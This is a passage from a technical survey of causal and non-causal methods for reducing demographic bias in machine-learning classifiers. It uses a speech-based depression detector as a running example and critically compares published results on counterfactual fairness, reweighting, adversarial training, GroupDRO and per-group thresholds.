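Leaving the demographic attribute out can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars, though they are no more likely to be aggressive or have accidents. A price based on color alone overcharges them. In a linear model, a regression that uses both color and race corrects for this preference and recovers aggressiveness exactly.

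The method requires equations for how the attribute affects the other variables, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not fully verify them. They describe three levels of assumptions. Under the weakest, the predictor uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect, but there may be no such variables. The second level adds a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge. The strongest assumes that each recorded variable is the sum of the attribute's effect and an independent remainder, and the predictor uses the remainders.

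"Counterfactual Fairness" tested the last two levels on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The residuals from a regression on race and sex measure how far each student is from the average for students of the same race and sex.

| Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
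| Grades and exam only | 0.894 |
| Remainders | 0.918 |
| Hidden knowledge | 0.929 |

Counterfactual fairness raised the error by 5% to 6%. In simulations from the hidden-knowledge model, the predictor that used all inputs gave different predictions when race changed but nearly the same predictions when sex changed, because sex had little effect on grades or exam results in that model. These simulations assume that the model is correct, so they do not test whether it is.

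#### Counterfactual fairness and equal rates

If the recorded data determine U exactly, a counterfactually fair score has the same distribution in every group and so satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two requirements are practically equivalent, since any algorithm that satisfies parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. In its experiments, two simple benchmark algorithms were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness.

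*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. Kusner and colleagues had already noted that the equivalence can fail when the data allow only an estimate of the unobserved variables U. That estimate generally depends on the protected attribute, so the groups may receive positive predictions at different rates.

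Counterfactual fairness is very demanding for depression detection. If gender affects how often people become depressed, a counterfactually fair detector would have to ignore the resulting difference between women and men.

### Limiting the effect along chosen paths

Sometimes only part of an attribute's influence is unfair. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) consider a construction firm where an applicant's gender could affect hiring directly, through the applicant's number of children, or through a strength test. They regard the first two paths as unfair and the third as fair. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes along the chosen paths and keeps its reference value along the others.

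They prefer such effects to comparisons of group rates, because group rates can hide discrimination. In an invented dataset, an employer hires 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without one, which looks almost neutral. But nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, whom the employer favors, and nearly all the others are women. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of people without one.

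Nabi and Shpitser's method fits a statistical model as closely as possible to the data while keeping the unfair effect within chosen limits. They describe the result as a model of a "fair world" that otherwise resembles the real one. But new applicants come from the real world, and their data carry the unfair influence. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also discusses this difficulty. Nabi and Shpitser ignore an applicant's own values for the affected variables and instead average over the values that the fair model predicts.

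The averaging can discard a lot of information. Suppose half the people in the example have A = 1 and the variance of U is 1. Removing A from the equation for Y and refitting gives 0.8 + 3.4M. The simplest version of Nabi and Shpitser's method then replaces M with its group average, which is 1 for people with A = 1, so everyone in that group gets a score of 4.2, whatever their test result.

Nabi and Shpitser tested the approach on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, treating the direct path from race to predicted reoffending as unfair and the path through earlier convictions as fair. Without a constraint, changing race from Caucasian to African-American multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out lowered it to 64.0%.

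In census data on income, they blocked both the direct path from gender and the paths through marital status. Without this constraint, the effect along these paths multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Removing the effect lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. About three quarters of the people in this dataset have low incomes, so a program that always predicted "low" would be at least as accurate.

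Nabi and Shpitser also argue that leaving out the attribute does not remove discrimination. That is true of the income data, where gender can still act through marital status. Their other example, an approximation of the COMPAS score built without race, is less convincing. They estimated a direct effect of 2.1 on the odds scale. But a score that does not use race cannot change when only race changes, so its natural direct effect must be 1 on that scale, meaning no effect. The figure of 2.1 seems to describe an outcome that still depends on race after the other inputs are known.

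*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) develops the same idea for a different goal, minimizing prediction error while constraining the effects along unfair paths.

### Correcting the variables on an unfair path

Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objects that averaging discards information about the individual. Her method instead corrects the affected variables. It uses the same three steps as counterfactual fairness but changes the attribute only along the unfair paths.

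If only the direct path in the example is unfair, the test result needs no correction and the score is 6. If the path through the test is unfair too, the method infers that U is 1, lowers the test result from 2 to 1, and gives a score of 3. If only the path through the test is unfair, the score is 5.

The advantage is clearer when one variable carries both fair and unfair influence. Suppose a third variable is L = 2A + M + V, and the outcome is Y = 2A + 3M + L. A person with A, U and V all equal to 1 has M = 2, L = 5 and a full score of 13. Suppose also that A's direct effects on Y and M are unfair, but its direct effect on L is fair. The correction lowers M to 1, which lowers L to 4, and the fair score is 3 + 4 = 7. L keeps the 2 points that come directly from A and loses only the 1 point that came from A through M.

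All of this depends on having the right equations. If the real effect of A on M is more complicated than the model allows, the inferred U will still contain some of A's influence, and so will the corrected score. Chiappa therefore uses a neural network to estimate the hidden variables and trains it so that the estimates depend as little as possible on the attribute. The method still requires each person's attribute at prediction time, because it corrects only people without the reference value.

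### Blocking the direct path without the attribute

A simpler method is to train a model without the attribute, but other variables can then take its place. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives the example of lending clerks who charge non-white applicants higher interest. A model trained on those decisions without race as an input learns to charge more in neighborhoods with fewer white residents. American banks once discriminated in a similar way, through redlining.

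The running example has the same problem. Without A, the best linear prediction is 0.8 + 3.4M, so the weight on the test result rises from 3 to 3.4. The extra 0.4 recovers part of A's direct effect, because people with high test results more often have A = 1.

Grabowicz and colleagues therefore train the model with the attribute and remove it afterwards. For each person, the model makes a prediction for every possible value of the attribute, and the final score is their average, weighted by how common each value is:

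score = sum over a of f(a, m) × P(A = a).

With equal numbers in both groups, the example person gets (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. Everyone's score is 3M + 1, so the test keeps its original weight of 3. Removing the direct path gave a score of 6 because the reference was A = 0, and the score would be 8 with A = 1. Averaging avoids this arbitrary choice of reference.

Averaging also avoids assumptions about how the attribute and the other variables are related. Grabowicz and colleagues report that averaging prevented direct discrimination, reduced several differences between groups and kept accuracy relatively high. But it does not block the indirect path, so it does not protect against unfairness in the test itself.

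A depression detector could use the same approach by scoring each recording once as a woman's and once as a man's, then averaging the two scores. A clinic would not have to record patients' gender, and the detector would not need an artificial "gender unknown" state. But because women's and men's voices overlap so little, one of the two scores would often be unreliable.

#### A penalty during training

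Di Stefano and colleagues prevent the problem during training. Their target is the controlled direct effect, the change in the outcome when the attribute changes and the other variables stay fixed. The model never receives the attribute as an input, but the training program uses it to calculate a penalty:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × fairness penalty.

The program first estimates each person's propensity score, the probability of belonging to the protected group given the other variables. At every training step, it fits a small regression of the model's current predictions on the propensity score and the attribute. The penalty grows if the attribute still helps to explain the predictions, or if the predictions depend on the propensity score more strongly than a "fair target" would. In this target, half the direct effect is subtracted from one group and added to the other. In the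 running example, the target is 3M + 1, the same as the averaged score.

They tested the penalty on artificial data with ten variables unrelated to the attribute, four that carried its indirect effect, and two proxies that were related to the attribute but did not affect the outcome. As the penalty increased, the weights on the proxies and on the variables carrying the indirect effect shrank towards the values used to generate the data. Those values were zero for the proxies and equal for the other two kinds of variables. A penalty that equalized the groups' average scores led to very different weights.

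On real data they measured the parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Data and model | Performance without penalty | With penalty | Parity gap without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, boosted trees | 0.85 accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.82 accuracy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | 0.96 precision | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
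| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 precision | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The credit data covered 71,809 customers, and the protected attribute was being over or under 50. Precision, the share of approved customers who do not default, fell from 0.96 to 0.89, so defaults among approved customers rose from 4% to 11%, a substantial increase for a lender. The parity gap is also only a rough measure of success, because it includes indirect effects that the penalty is meant to leave unchanged. The small regression provides better evidence, with the attribute's coefficients approaching zero for the boosted trees on the income test data.

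### What blocking each path costs

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in prediction error caused by blocking one path. Measuring this loss for each path shows which constraint increases the error most. They illustrate it with a linear model of the same form as the running example.

With their definitions, the full score in the example has no error and a gap of 5 between the groups' average scores. Removing the direct path leaves 3M, which reduces the gap to 3 and raises the mean squared error to 2. Removing the indirect path as well reduces the gap to 0 and raises the error to 21.5. The published formula makes one term half its correct size, so these figures come from redoing the algebra. Removing the direct path therefore adds 1 unit of error for each point it takes off the gap, and removing the indirect path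 adds 6.5.

The loss attributed to each path depends on which one is blocked first. Blocking the indirect path first gives a loss of 13.5 for the indirect path and 8 for the direct path, compared with 19.5 and 2 when the direct path is blocked first. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, which gives a loss of 16.5 for the indirect path and 5 for the direct path.

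Some of this loss of accuracy comes from the simplicity of the example. Its predictors have no constant term, and adding a constant to the score without the direct path reduces the error from 2 to 1. The final predictor also gives everyone a score of zero, because the example requires the direct and indirect effects each to be zero. The counterfactually fair score 3U has an effect of +3 through the test and a direct effect of −3, which cancel out. It also closes the gap, with an error of 12.5, or 6.25 with a constant.

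Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from several real datasets that fairness and accuracy are almost always in conflict. Other researchers have found the conflict negligible, a disagreement that Plečko and Bareinboim attribute partly to different definitions of fairness. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so when predictions are already good, enforcing equalized odds may reduce accuracy very little. But blocking a causal path that affects the outcome removes useful information however good the predictor is.

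### Edited photographs of faces

It is hard to know how the same person would look with a different protected attribute. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) approximated such images by using an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in two photograph collections, CelebA and LFW. The task is to recognize blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

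They edited 720 CelebA and 632 LFW photographs and asked five people to compare each original with its edited version. The reviewers checked that features such as facial hair, jawline and skin texture had changed and that the rest of the face had not. Only 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs passed. Five other people then confirmed that the apparent sex had changed in 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs, and that hair color and smiling had usually stayed the same.

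Jung and colleagues measured fairness in two ways. The first is the share of predictions that change when the photograph is edited. The second, the equalized-odds gap, is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer to people with the same true label. Counterfactual pairing trains a network to represent the original and edited photographs the same way, so it should directly reduce the first measure.

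| Data and training | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
| CelebA, counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| CelebA, counterfactual distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |
| LFW, ordinary | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| LFW, counterfactual pairing | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| LFW, counterfactual distillation | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 |

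On CelebA, pairing reduced the share of predictions changed by the edits from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the equalized-odds gap between women and men rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points.

Jung and colleagues explain this by hair length, which differs between the sexes but which the edits were meant to preserve. A network trained to ignore jawlines and beards can use hair length as a substitute, and comparing original and edited photographs will not reveal it. Changing hair length separately altered 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4% of the predictions from the classifier trained by pairing. They also prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's equalized-odds gap cannot exceed a limit set by its sensitivity to such related features, so high sensitivity allows a large gap but does not guarantee one.

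A test with artificial data supports this explanation. Jung and colleagues added two kinds of visual noise to small photographs, one to represent the protected attribute and the other to represent a related feature, so they could control how often the two occurred together. When the two kinds of noise appeared together 80% of the time, pairing reduced the share of changed predictions from 17.9% to 2.1% but widened the equalized-odds gap from 27.5 to 33.2 points.

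Their alternative, counterfactual distillation, starts with an ordinary classifier as a "teacher". For each pair of photographs, the program averages the teacher's internal representations of the original and the edited version, then trains a new network to match that average for both. The ordinary classifier relies less on hair length than the one trained by pairing, so the new network does too. On CelebA, the equalized-odds gap fell to 13.2 points, and changing hair length altered only 10.9% of predictions.

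On CelebA, counterfactual distillation had only a small advantage over the best alternative, an earlier distillation method designed for group fairness, with edited photographs added to its training data. The alternative had a gap of 14.4 points, but fewer of its predictions changed after editing (3.9%) and it was slightly more accurate (93.8%) than counterfactual distillation. On LFW, 19.4% of its predictions changed, many more than with counterfactual distillation.

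The results also depend on a debatable assumption about what sex causes. Jung and colleagues define sex by physical features and treat hair length as correlated with sex but not caused by it. If social expectations lead women and men to wear their hair differently, a true counterfactual photograph might need different hair too. A depression detector trained on recordings with altered pitch could have the same weakness, because it might start relying on differences in women's and men's word choices.

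### Locating a shortcut inside a network

The mediator can be a property of the person or a neuron or layer inside the network. Using part of the network as the mediator lets researchers look for where a shortcut operates. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they give the network the original input but set that neuron to the value it would have if the attribute were different. To measure the direct effect, they change the attribute in the input and hold the neuron at its original value.

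Here, "direct" instead refers to every route through the network that avoids the chosen neuron, including routes that carry legitimate evidence. A large indirect effect through a neuron shows where the attribute influences the output, but not whether that influence is fair.

In *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis*, Da, Bossa and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to BERT, a language model, after training it to classify text as positive or negative. They compared sentences that differed only in gender, such as "this man made me feel angry" and "this woman made me feel angry", and found the layers that contributed most to differences in the output. They then retrained only those layers on such pairs. Retraining the whole network can damage its other abilities, but they report that retraining only these layers improved gender fairness without lowering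 accuracy.

#### Activation steering

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) change a network's internal values at prediction time, so the network needs no retraining. They studied TabPFN, a network that classifies data in tables, on two tasks: predicting urinary tract infections in small children and reoffending among COMPAS defendants. Race was the protected attribute in both.

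One method first switches off each layer of a 12-layer network in turn and measures how much the effect of race on the predictions falls. It then runs the network on pairs of records with different races and takes the difference between the internal values at the most influential layer. This difference, called a steering vector, points in the direction in which the network represents race. Adding a multiple of it to the layer's values shifts the network's representation away from race.

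They made some pairs by changing only the entry for race, and others by also having a language model change any other entries it predicted race would affect. Two datasets and two kinds of pairs gave them four steering vectors, and they tested each on both tasks.

The total effect of race, measured as the average change in predicted probability, fell in seven of the eight tests. Vectors from the simple changes lowered it by 9 to 15 percentage points in three tests. In the fourth, which used COMPAS data both to make the vector and to test it, the effect rose by 17 points. Vectors from the language model's changes lowered it by 2 to 9 points. One of the simple vectors reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 points, while the language model's vectors reduced it by at most 2.

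Most of the reduction was in the direct effect, and the indirect effect sometimes rose slightly. Anderson and colleagues chose the vectors to reduce the total effect and suggest that others could target the indirect effect specifically.

There is little evidence that the steered layer is specifically where the network represents race. Switching off the most influential layer removed only 1.6% of the effect of race, and the next layer accounted for 1.3%. Steering can still work there because it changes the combined result of all the earlier layers, not just what that layer adds. Comparing the steering vectors with random vectors of the same strength would be useful, since anything that makes a network less responsive to its inputs in general will also make it less responsive to race.

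### Choosing among the methods

A clinic that does not record gender could use averaging, the training penalty, or training on edited examples. Averaging and the penalty leave indirect effects in place, and training on edited examples removes only the differences that the edits reproduce. The last column of the table gives the score for the person with A = 1 and U = 1.

| Method | What it blocks | When it acts | Attribute needed at prediction time | Example score |
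|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Direct path in theory, group average at full strength | After scoring | Yes | 3 |
| Kusner and colleagues | All paths from the attribute | Before training and prediction | Usually, to infer U | 3 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Chosen paths | During training and prediction | Depends on the version | 4.2 (direct path) |
| Chiappa | Chosen paths | At prediction time | Yes | 6 (direct path) or 3 (both paths) |
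| Grabowicz and colleagues | Direct path | After training | No | 7 |
| Di Stefano and colleagues | Direct path | During training | No | Close to 7 |
| Jung and colleagues | Effects of the edited features | During training | No | Not applicable |
| Da and colleagues | Effects through selected layers | During retraining | No | Not applicable |
| Anderson and colleagues | Total effect, by changing one layer's values | At prediction time | Yes, as a model input | Not applicable |

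## Methods that do not rely on separating causal paths

A developer can also reduce a demographic shortcut without deciding which causal paths are fair. The usual methods change the inputs, the weight of each training example, the training objective or the final cut-off. They do not require estimating a direct effect, but each has a drawback.

### Leaving the attribute out

The simplest approach is to remove gender from the detector's inputs. This fails if the other inputs reveal gender, as voices and faces usually do. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained ordinary networks to recognize gender in UTKFace, a collection of 23,000 face photographs. The networks were right 92.8% of the time, and Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with no extra training for the task, was right 97.3% of the time. Networks can also learn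 demographic information without being trained to. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained only to find disease in chest X-rays still had internal features that differed between demographic groups.

In the earlier example of ambiguous voices, removing the gender entry changes little. Suppose 95% of women sound female and 95% of men sound male, whether or not they are depressed. Without the gender entry, the detector would give an ambiguous, female-sounding voice a 54% chance of depression and an ambiguous, male-sounding voice 40%, compared with 55% and 39% for women and men with the entry. It would therefore still flag nearly the same people, plus a few men who sound female. With these base rates, the shortcut works as long as voices indicate gender correctly more than 71% of the time.

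### Reweighting the training data

Sub-sampling breaks the link between gender and diagnosis by discarding people, which left 76 of the 142 in the speech training set. Reweighting keeps everyone but makes some people count more than others in the training loss. The weight for a person of gender g with diagnosis d is

weight = (number of people of gender g × number with diagnosis d) ÷ (142 × number with both).

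For depressed men, this is (79 × 43) ÷ (142 × 19) = 1.26. A simpler rule makes the weight inversely proportional to the size of the group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) adapts this simpler rule for image classifiers. The table shows the weights for the four groups under both rules.

| Group | People | Weight from the formula | Weighted total | Weight for equal groups | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
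| Women, not depressed | 39 | 1.13 | 43.9 | 0.91 | 35.5 |
| Women, depressed | 24 | 0.79 | 19.1 | 1.48 | 35.5 |
| Men, not depressed | 60 | 0.92 | 55.1 | 0.59 | 35.5 |
| Men, depressed | 19 | 1.26 | 23.9 | 1.87 | 35.5 |

With the formula's weights, 19.1 of 63 women and 23.9 of 79 men are depressed, which is 30.3% of each, so gender no longer predicts the diagnosis. The overall rate stays at 30.3%. With equal groups, the rate is 50% for both genders.

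The choice of weights affects who gets a diagnosis. Under the formula's weights, an ambiguous voice means a 46% chance of depression, so the detector flags nobody with such a voice. Under equal weights it means a 67% chance, so the detector flags everyone with such a voice. The cut-offs worked out earlier, of 59% and 42%, and of 38% and 24%, lead to the same decisions, but in this example a reweighted detector can make them without knowing the speaker's gender.

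Unequal weights make the training data less informative because a few people have a large influence. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This gives 139 people for the formula's weights and 117 for equal groups, compared with the 76 left by sub-sampling.

However, reweighting adds no new voices. There are still only 19 depressed men, and a large network can memorize them all. Once it labels every training example correctly and confidently, the loss is close to zero in every group, and multiplying it by a weight has almost no effect. Junias and colleagues cite studies in which reweighting improved fairness and preserved accuracy when predicting depression from medical records and questionnaires, but such data usually require smaller models than speech does.

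### Hiding the attribute with an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict gender from the depression detector's internal features. Training reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the layers that produce those features, so those layers change in the direction that makes gender harder to predict. The diagnosis loss keeps the features useful for detecting depression, and a coefficient λ balances the two goals. *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* raises λ from about 0.01 to 1 over 200 training steps.

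In that study, the gender gap in detecting depression hardly changed, but the gap for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in the same interviews narrowed. Before adversarial training, the three speech models' F1 scores for PTSD were 8.7, 25.2 and 38.7 points higher for men than for women. Afterwards the gaps were 2.9, 17.1 and 8.9 points, and average F1 had risen by 1.3 to 5.8 points. The largest reduction is doubtful because that model's overall F1 for PTSD is higher than its F1 for either gender, an inconsistency that also appears in some of the depression scores.

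If the method fully succeeds, the features have the same distribution for women and men, so any classifier that uses only those features must flag both at the same rate, which forces errors when base rates differ. Petersen and colleagues point out that the method can also treat similar patients differently. Suppose the depressed women in a study are more severely ill than the depressed men. To match the two distributions, the network has to represent a severely ill woman the same way as a moderately ill man, so both get the same risk score. A match found in one clinic's data also may not hold in another's, where the features may still reveal gender.

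In practice, the features hide gender only from the discriminator used in training. A stronger discriminator might still detect it, as happened with speakers' identities in the tests described earlier.

### Penalizing dependence given the label

A developer can require a classifier's predictions to be independent of gender among people with the same diagnosis, rather than hiding gender altogether. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) derives this condition from a causal graph in which the label causes the input, as when depression changes a person's voice. The graph includes common causes, biased selection and mediators, and the paper proves that making the prediction independent of the attribute given the true label covers all of them, so nobody has to measure the paths separately.

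They measure departures from independence with distance correlation. For every pair of people with the same label, one takes the difference in gender and the difference in predicted score, then subtracts the averages and checks whether the two differences tend to be large together. Take four depressed people. If two women score 0.8 and two men score 0.4, the distance correlation is 1. If one woman and one man score 0.8 and the other two score 0.4, it is 0. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects cases in which women and men have the same average score but women's scores are more spread out. The training loss is

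loss = prediction error + λ × distance correlation of prediction and attribute, given the label.

The detector needs gender during training but not at prediction time. The standard calculation of the penalty for a batch of n recordings stores n³ numbers, which is too many for most hardware. Kavak and colleagues rearranged the algebra to store only n². They also offer a version that estimates the penalty from a random sample of reference points.

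This penalty does not force errors as adversarial training does, because a perfect detector satisfies its condition even when base rates differ. But an imperfect detector's scores generally cannot both satisfy the condition and be calibrated for each gender. The method also requires every combination of label and attribute to occur in the training data, and the estimate is unreliable if one combination is rare. For example, a batch of 32 people from the speech training set would contain about four depressed men.

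### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group can have a high loss without much effect on the average. Worst-group training instead minimizes the highest loss of any group. A widely used version, GroupDRO, gradually increases the weight of whichever groups have the highest losses. In the speech data, the extra weight would probably go to the 19 depressed men.

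That makes memorization a serious problem. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports that a low training loss for the worst group does not guarantee a low test loss. The method also needs a carefully tuned penalty on large network weights. One alternative is to train the network normally and then retrain only its last layer on balanced groups. A speech detector could then learn its features from all 142 people and use the balanced set of 76 only to retrain the last layer.

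*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares these methods on image sets, most with only 800 training examples. GroupDRO usually did better than last-layer retraining. On one artificial set, the original network misclassified nearly all the minority examples, and GroupDRO classified about half of them correctly. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions to find and correct shortcuts produced larger gains on average.

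When Junias and colleagues trained a depression detector on transcripts, they compared worst-group training with a penalty on the difference between groups:

loss = average loss + λ × largest difference between two groups' losses.

Junias and colleagues found that the penalty made true positive rates more equal but lowered accuracy, and they judged worst-group training the better compromise. A penalty on differences is risky because it also falls when the better-off group gets worse. With two groups of equal size, harming the better-off group lowers the total loss once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.5. Junias and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.4, so this does not explain why accuracy fell.

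### Setting a threshold for each group

Choosing separate cut-offs for women and men after training takes the least work of any method, because it leaves the network unchanged. The developer can aim for an explicit target on held-out data, such as equal true positive rates, whereas subtraction sets the cut-offs indirectly through the reference constant.

Like subtraction, this method needs each person's gender at prediction time and may raise legal objections. The held-out data must also include enough people. The original development set of the speech interviews has only 12 depressed participants. If half of them were women, classifying one person differently would change the true positive rate for that person's gender by about 17 percentage points.

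### Whether complex methods beat tuned simple ones

Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. For each method and dataset, they tuned the optimizer, learning rate and other settings, then averaged five runs. The study took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. The table shows how often each of seven methods helped or harmed the two groups in the test data, compared with tuned ordinary training.

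| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-off group gains | Both groups lose | Only the better-off group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty on group gaps | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group thresholds (six datasets) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

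The most successful method, RandAugment, trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, such as rotated or recolored ones. It was not designed for fairness, and it mostly improved the classifier for everyone. Tan and colleagues recommend trying it first, but it raised overall performance by only 0.2 to 1.6 points and narrowed the gap between groups on just two of the seven datasets.

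Gains this small can easily disappear in new data. Last-layer retraining improved results for both groups on all seven datasets in the validation data, which Tan and colleagues used to select the models, but on only two in the test data.

The table also favors ordinary training because it shows only how well the classifier performs for each group. Methods that target another measure of fairness can outperform it on that measure. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the penalty on group gaps raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100 and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%, a tradeoff many developers would accept. On the same dataset, adversarial training, GroupDRO, resampling and group thresholds all had slightly lower equalized-odds scores than ordinary training.

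Some of the highest fairness scores are suspicious. On two sets of skin images, using a separate threshold for each group scored above 99 for both equalized odds and equal rates of positive predictions. If disease rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy both exactly only by flagging healthy and ill people equally often, for instance by labeling everyone healthy. Tan and colleagues measured performance on these datasets by how well the classifier ranks patients (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold and so would not reveal such a failure.

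#### Why other comparisons find larger gains

Kavak and colleagues report much larger improvements. They trained on data with a strong shortcut and tested on data without it. The FairFace task was to recognize a person's labeled sex, with skin tone as the shortcut. The Waterbirds task was to recognize birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The MNLI task was to judge how two sentences relate, where negation words often predicted the label. The figures are balanced accuracy for FairFace and Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy for MNLI, all in percent.

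| Training | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 | 73.0 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial | 84.6 | 84.5 | 35.6 |
| GroupDRO | 84.0 | 86.5 | 75.5 |
| Distance correlation, sampled | 86.0 | 86.7 | 75.1 |
| Distance correlation, exact | 85.0 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary, on data without the shortcut | 90.4 | 90.8 | – |

The new penalty beats GroupDRO by one to two points on FairFace, but on the other two datasets the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Adversarial training did well on images but made results on MNLI far worse, which supports Hu and colleagues' description of it as unstable. The comparison doesn't include plain reweighting, so it is unclear whether the simplest correction would have been enough.

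The two benchmarks' results are compatible. Tan and colleagues list different proportions in the training and test data only for Waterbirds, where many methods improved both accuracy and fairness. They conclude that artificial shortcuts may be easier to remove than real differences between social groups. Another likely reason for the improvements is that the test data break the link between attribute and label, penalizing any model that relies on it, as in the reversed test for visual questions.

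Unequal tuning can also exaggerate gains. Tan and colleagues found that the optimizer and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and fairness. Yet *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same learning rate for its new method and five competitors, though a single rate may suit some methods better than others. It also tunes the strength of the new method's penalty on validation data.

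At least one recent result favors a more complex method. *OxEnsemble* (2025) reports that a group of networks trained jointly for fairness and accuracy beat every competing method on HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, two skin image datasets that Tan and colleagues also used, and did so with two network designs. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and Tan and colleagues did not include it.

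### Whether a correction reaches the model's internal reasoning

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods correct only the data or the output and neglect how the model reaches its decision. This is true of adjusting thresholds but wrong about adversarial training, which changes the internal features directly, and about reweighting, which changes what the network learns. The criticism also applies to subtraction, because the fused branch still receives gender as an input, and anyone inspecting its inputs could read off the gender without error.

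Hu and colleagues' method could still improve the fused branch during training, because the gender branch is supposed to absorb the shortcut. Experiments on text give reason to doubt this. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines language models trained alongside a separate model of the shortcut. One of the training methods it covers adds the two models' log probabilities, much as Hu and colleagues add their branches' logits.

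The task was again to judge how two sentences relate. Models often label a sentence as following from another if it uses the same words. After correction, accuracy on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 39% to 65%. Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect shared words from the model's internal features. They scored how much the features helped the probe, with 1 meaning no help. The score rose from 3.2 to 4.0, so shared words had become easier to detect from the features even though they affected the model's answers less.

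They found that models with better answers tended to have a more readable shortcut in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, each based on six to eight models. This may be because the main model has to recognize the shortcut to offset the other model's contribution. These shortcuts were in wording, but Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, also used probes to expose superficial corrections of gender bias.

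A probe can detect an attribute that the model does not use, so it cannot show whether a correction worked. It can, however, refute the claim that a method removed gender from the model's reasoning. Hu and colleagues do not report a probe test.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare subtraction with an ordinary detector that has gender as an input, one without it, a reweighted detector and one with a threshold for each gender. Each method would be tried with the same number of combinations of settings, including the optimizer, learning rate and stopping point. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) similarly uses a random search over every method's settings. It also notes that all the methods it compares use group labels to choose the final model, even those that train without them.

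The rule for choosing a version of each method should be the same for every method and fixed in advance. Jung and colleagues chose the version with the fewest changed predictions among those that kept at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy. A comparison of depression detectors could use the gap in equalized odds instead.

Repeated runs are essential because the reported gains are small. The F1 score of Kang and colleagues' speech detector had a standard deviation of 0.034 between runs. If other detectors vary as much, a study would need about 23 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.028, the larger of the two gains that Hu and colleagues found. More runs do not make up for too few participants. Even if all 189 participants were tested once, the test cases would include only 31 depressed women and 26 depressed men, and the difference between their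 true positive rates would have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points.

The test should also cover both unchanged and changed base rates. If only the base rates differ, a detector keeps its true and false positive rates, so one can calculate its accuracy for each case:

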